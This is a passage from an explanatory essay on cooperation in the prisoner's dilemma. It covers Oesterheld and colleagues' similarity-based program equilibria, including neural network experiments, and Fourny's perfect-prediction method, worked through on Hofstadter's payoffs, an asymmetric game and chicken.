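A different measure of similarity can restore full cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against a hostile opponent, including some lopsided outcomes, some measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium of a symmetric game gives both players the same payoff. But this second theorem only covers games in which each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff regardless of the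 other's move, which isn't true of Hofstadter's payoffs.

The researchers tested the idea with neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation pays −1 and full defection pays −5. When two networks took turns learning to do well against each other, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

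None of this requires evidential decision theory. Ann's choice of policy affects the number that Bob's policy receives, so a causal decision theorist has an ordinary reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar ones. Oesterheld and colleagues say they avoid the philosophical problem by analyzing the game from the policy designers' position. The problem remains for two people who have to choose a move without any such signal.

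### Perfect prediction

Fourny keeps the players in separate rooms and assumes more about what they know. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, they satisfy two conditions in every possible world, meaning every way the game could have gone:

- They correctly predict each other's moves.
- They are rational.

Like causal decision theory, Fourny's approach asks what would have happened if Ann had moved differently. But it assumes that Bob would have predicted that move too, so his move could also have been different. Fourny therefore treats it as a third kind of decision theory, separate from causal and evidential decision theory.

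The method crosses out whole outcomes instead of single moves. In each round, you find the payoff that each player can guarantee herself, counting only the outcomes that are left. Then you cross out every outcome that gives some player less than that. In the prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, it goes like this:

1. Cooperating guarantees at least 0 and defecting at least 1, so each player can guarantee herself 1.
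2. Cross out the two outcomes where one player gets 0. If Ann knew that she would get 0 by cooperating, she would be irrational not to defect.
3. Only the matching outcomes are left. Cooperating now guarantees 3 and defecting guarantees 1.
4. Cross out mutual defection. If Ann had cooperated instead, both players would still have been rational and would still have known the outcome. So Bob could not have defected, because step 2 ruled that out, and she would have got 3.
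5. Only mutual cooperation is left.

Fourny also checks that cooperating is rational. If Ann had defected, Bob would have known and defected too rather than settle for 0, and she would have got 1 instead of 3.

This reaches Hofstadter's conclusion without using symmetry or assuming that the players match, so it can also be applied to asymmetric games. In one of Fourny's examples, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column:

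| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is Ann's best move whatever Bob does, and his best reply to it is Right, so the Nash equilibrium gives Ann 5 and Bob 6. Under Fourny's method, Ann can guarantee herself 5 with Bottom, and Bob can guarantee himself 3 with Right. Only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least that much. Among these outcomes, Ann can guarantee herself 6 with Top, and Bob can guarantee himself 8 with Left. That leaves only (6, 8), which is better for both than the Nash equilibrium.

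Fourny proves that if no player is ever indifferent between two outcomes, at most one outcome survives, and no other outcome is better for both players. But sometimes none survives. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. The first round crosses out the crash. After that, driving straight guarantees 3, and no outcome gives 3 to both, so none survives. Under Hofstadter's method, both should swerve. Fourny's method gave a solution for about two-thirds of roughly 205 million randomly generated games with three moves per player.

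It is also unclear whether players could meet Fourny's conditions. The argument that cooperating is rational involves a world in which Ann defects, but step 4 showed that she can't rationally defect if the conditions hold. Fourny accepts that such worlds are impossible and uses a logic that lets him reason about them. He conjectures that three conditions can't all hold in every possible world: that players are rational, that they predict each other correctly, and that they know everything that follows from what they know.

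Fourny adds that players only need to believe that they satisfy the conditions. An honest person who thinks that everyone can tell what she intends to do might therefore cooperate, even if she is wrong. But she has to believe that the predictions are perfect. If she thinks that Bob would foresee her move 99% of the time, Fourny's argument no longer applies, though the evidential calculation would still favor cooperating if she expected him to match her that often.
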